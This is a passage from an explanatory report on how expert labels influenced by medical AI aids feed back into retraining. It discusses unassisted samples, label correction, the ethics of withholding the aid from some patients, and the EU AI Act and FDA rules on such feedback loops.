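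A random sample of unassisted cases helps much less if developers mix it with the assisted cases. Suppose the hospital keeps 10% of cases unassisted. If developers train on all the labels, the old model's average weight in them falls only from 0.6 to 0.54, and the limit is 51.8. If they train on the unassisted 10% alone, the limit is 50.9, but they lose 90% of their data. They could compromise by giving the unassisted labels more weight.

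Unassisted labels also don't stop the drift caused by an error that recurs in every round, though they slow it. If each new model scores 1 point too high, the experts' and the model's scores rise by about 0.09 points per round instead of 0.2. After 50 rounds, they would still be more than 4 points too high.

Checking labels against patient outcomes before training each new model would keep errors from accumulating from one model to the next. But if the model rates a lump as harmless and the doctor doesn't order a biopsy, a missed cancer may never enter the training data. Developers would need to follow up some patients who had no biopsy, as well as those who did.

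Developers can sometimes correct biased labels instead of discarding them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied people classifying images of white blood cells. People tend to miss a larger share of cancerous cells when those cells are rare. In an experiment where 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes of seven students appeared to miss even more.

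In a later experiment on a crowdsourcing platform, the researchers asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They used cells with known answers to estimate the error in these probabilities, corrected the rest, and trained neural networks on the results. These networks were better at detecting cancerous cells and at estimating probabilities. A similar correction might work for labels that a model has shifted, but the researchers did not test this, and it too would need some answers from an independent source.

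### Who goes without the aid?

Keeping a random share of cases unassisted means withholding an aid from some patients. This is easy to justify when nobody knows if the aid helps. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, showing radiologists the model's output did not improve their accuracy on average. If that holds in a hospital, patients whose X-rays are read without the model lose nothing on average.

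Keeping some cases unassisted gets harder to justify as evidence grows that the aid helps. Suppose an aid prevents one serious error in every 200 cases, and a hospital with 10,000 cases a year keeps 5% of them unassisted. The hospital should expect two or three additional serious errors a year among those 500 patients. The unassisted cases allow a better model and earlier warning of drift, but these mainly benefit future patients. Research ethics normally requires consent, or at least independent review, before some people bear a risk for the sake of others.

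The hospital has alternatives that leave every patient with the aid:

- **Recording a first judgement** gives developers an unassisted label for each case, and the doctor then sees the output. She might put less effort into an answer she can change later, but Noti and Chen found no sign of this. People who always saw the score afterwards made first predictions at least as accurate as the model's 58% of the time, compared with 52% for people who never saw one.
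- **Reading old cases** puts no patient at risk, though it takes up experts' time, and they may judge differently when nothing depends on the answer.
- **Double reading** lets one doctor work without the model while a second uses it. This is most practical where two doctors already read every scan.

If a hospital withholds the aid for some patients, it can do so less often for those who would suffer most from a mistake. Developers can correct for this when they train the model by giving more weight to patients from groups selected less often. A patient assessed without the aid would count 50 times if their group had a 1-in-50 chance of selection, and ten times if it had a 1-in-10 chance. This works only if every kind of patient has some chance of being selected.

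The objection to withholding the tool's output is weaker when the tool shows what share of colleagues would withdraw life support, because nobody has shown that patients are better off when their doctor sees this percentage. Some families might prefer a doctor who hasn't seen it.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products such as medical devices, where other EU law requires an independent assessment. They also include systems for uses listed in an annex, such as judging job applicants, creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Models trained on expert judgement for hospitals, mortgage lenders and benefits agencies could therefore count as high-risk, depending on what they do.

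Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. These people must also be able to "remain aware" of possible automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

People can be aware of automation bias and still not resist it. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had read a warning followed the AI's wrong labels almost as often as people who hadn't. The researchers note that current legislation doesn't define what adequate human supervision involves. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to test whether using the system has changed how experts judge without it.

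Article 15(4) covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

It is less clear whether this covers a model that stays fixed while in use but that developers replace each year with a retrained version. Article 10, on data, partly fills the gap by requiring developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, especially where outputs influence future inputs. But none of these articles specifically requires developers to mark which labels experts produced with the model's help, or to keep a sample of cases that experts judged without it.

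These requirements don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### American rules

In the United States, developers can now submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make the changes it describes without another submission.

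The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the developer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The section on methods should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. These are recommendations, and they apply only to software that counts as a medical device.

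In its guidance, the FDA asks how developers will establish the reference standard, meaning the answers they use to judge the model. A reviewer could therefore ask whether the doctors who supplied those answers had seen the device's output. But the guidance doesn't specifically identify answers influenced by the device as a problem, or recommend that doctors judge some cases without it.

A developer could therefore retrain a model on assisted judgements, test it on other assisted judgements and meet the performance target in its plan. In the linear illustration, the gap between each model and the assisted judgements of the doctors using it falls from 4 points to 2 and then to 1. The model would seem to get more accurate with every update, even if the doctors had been right before they first used it.
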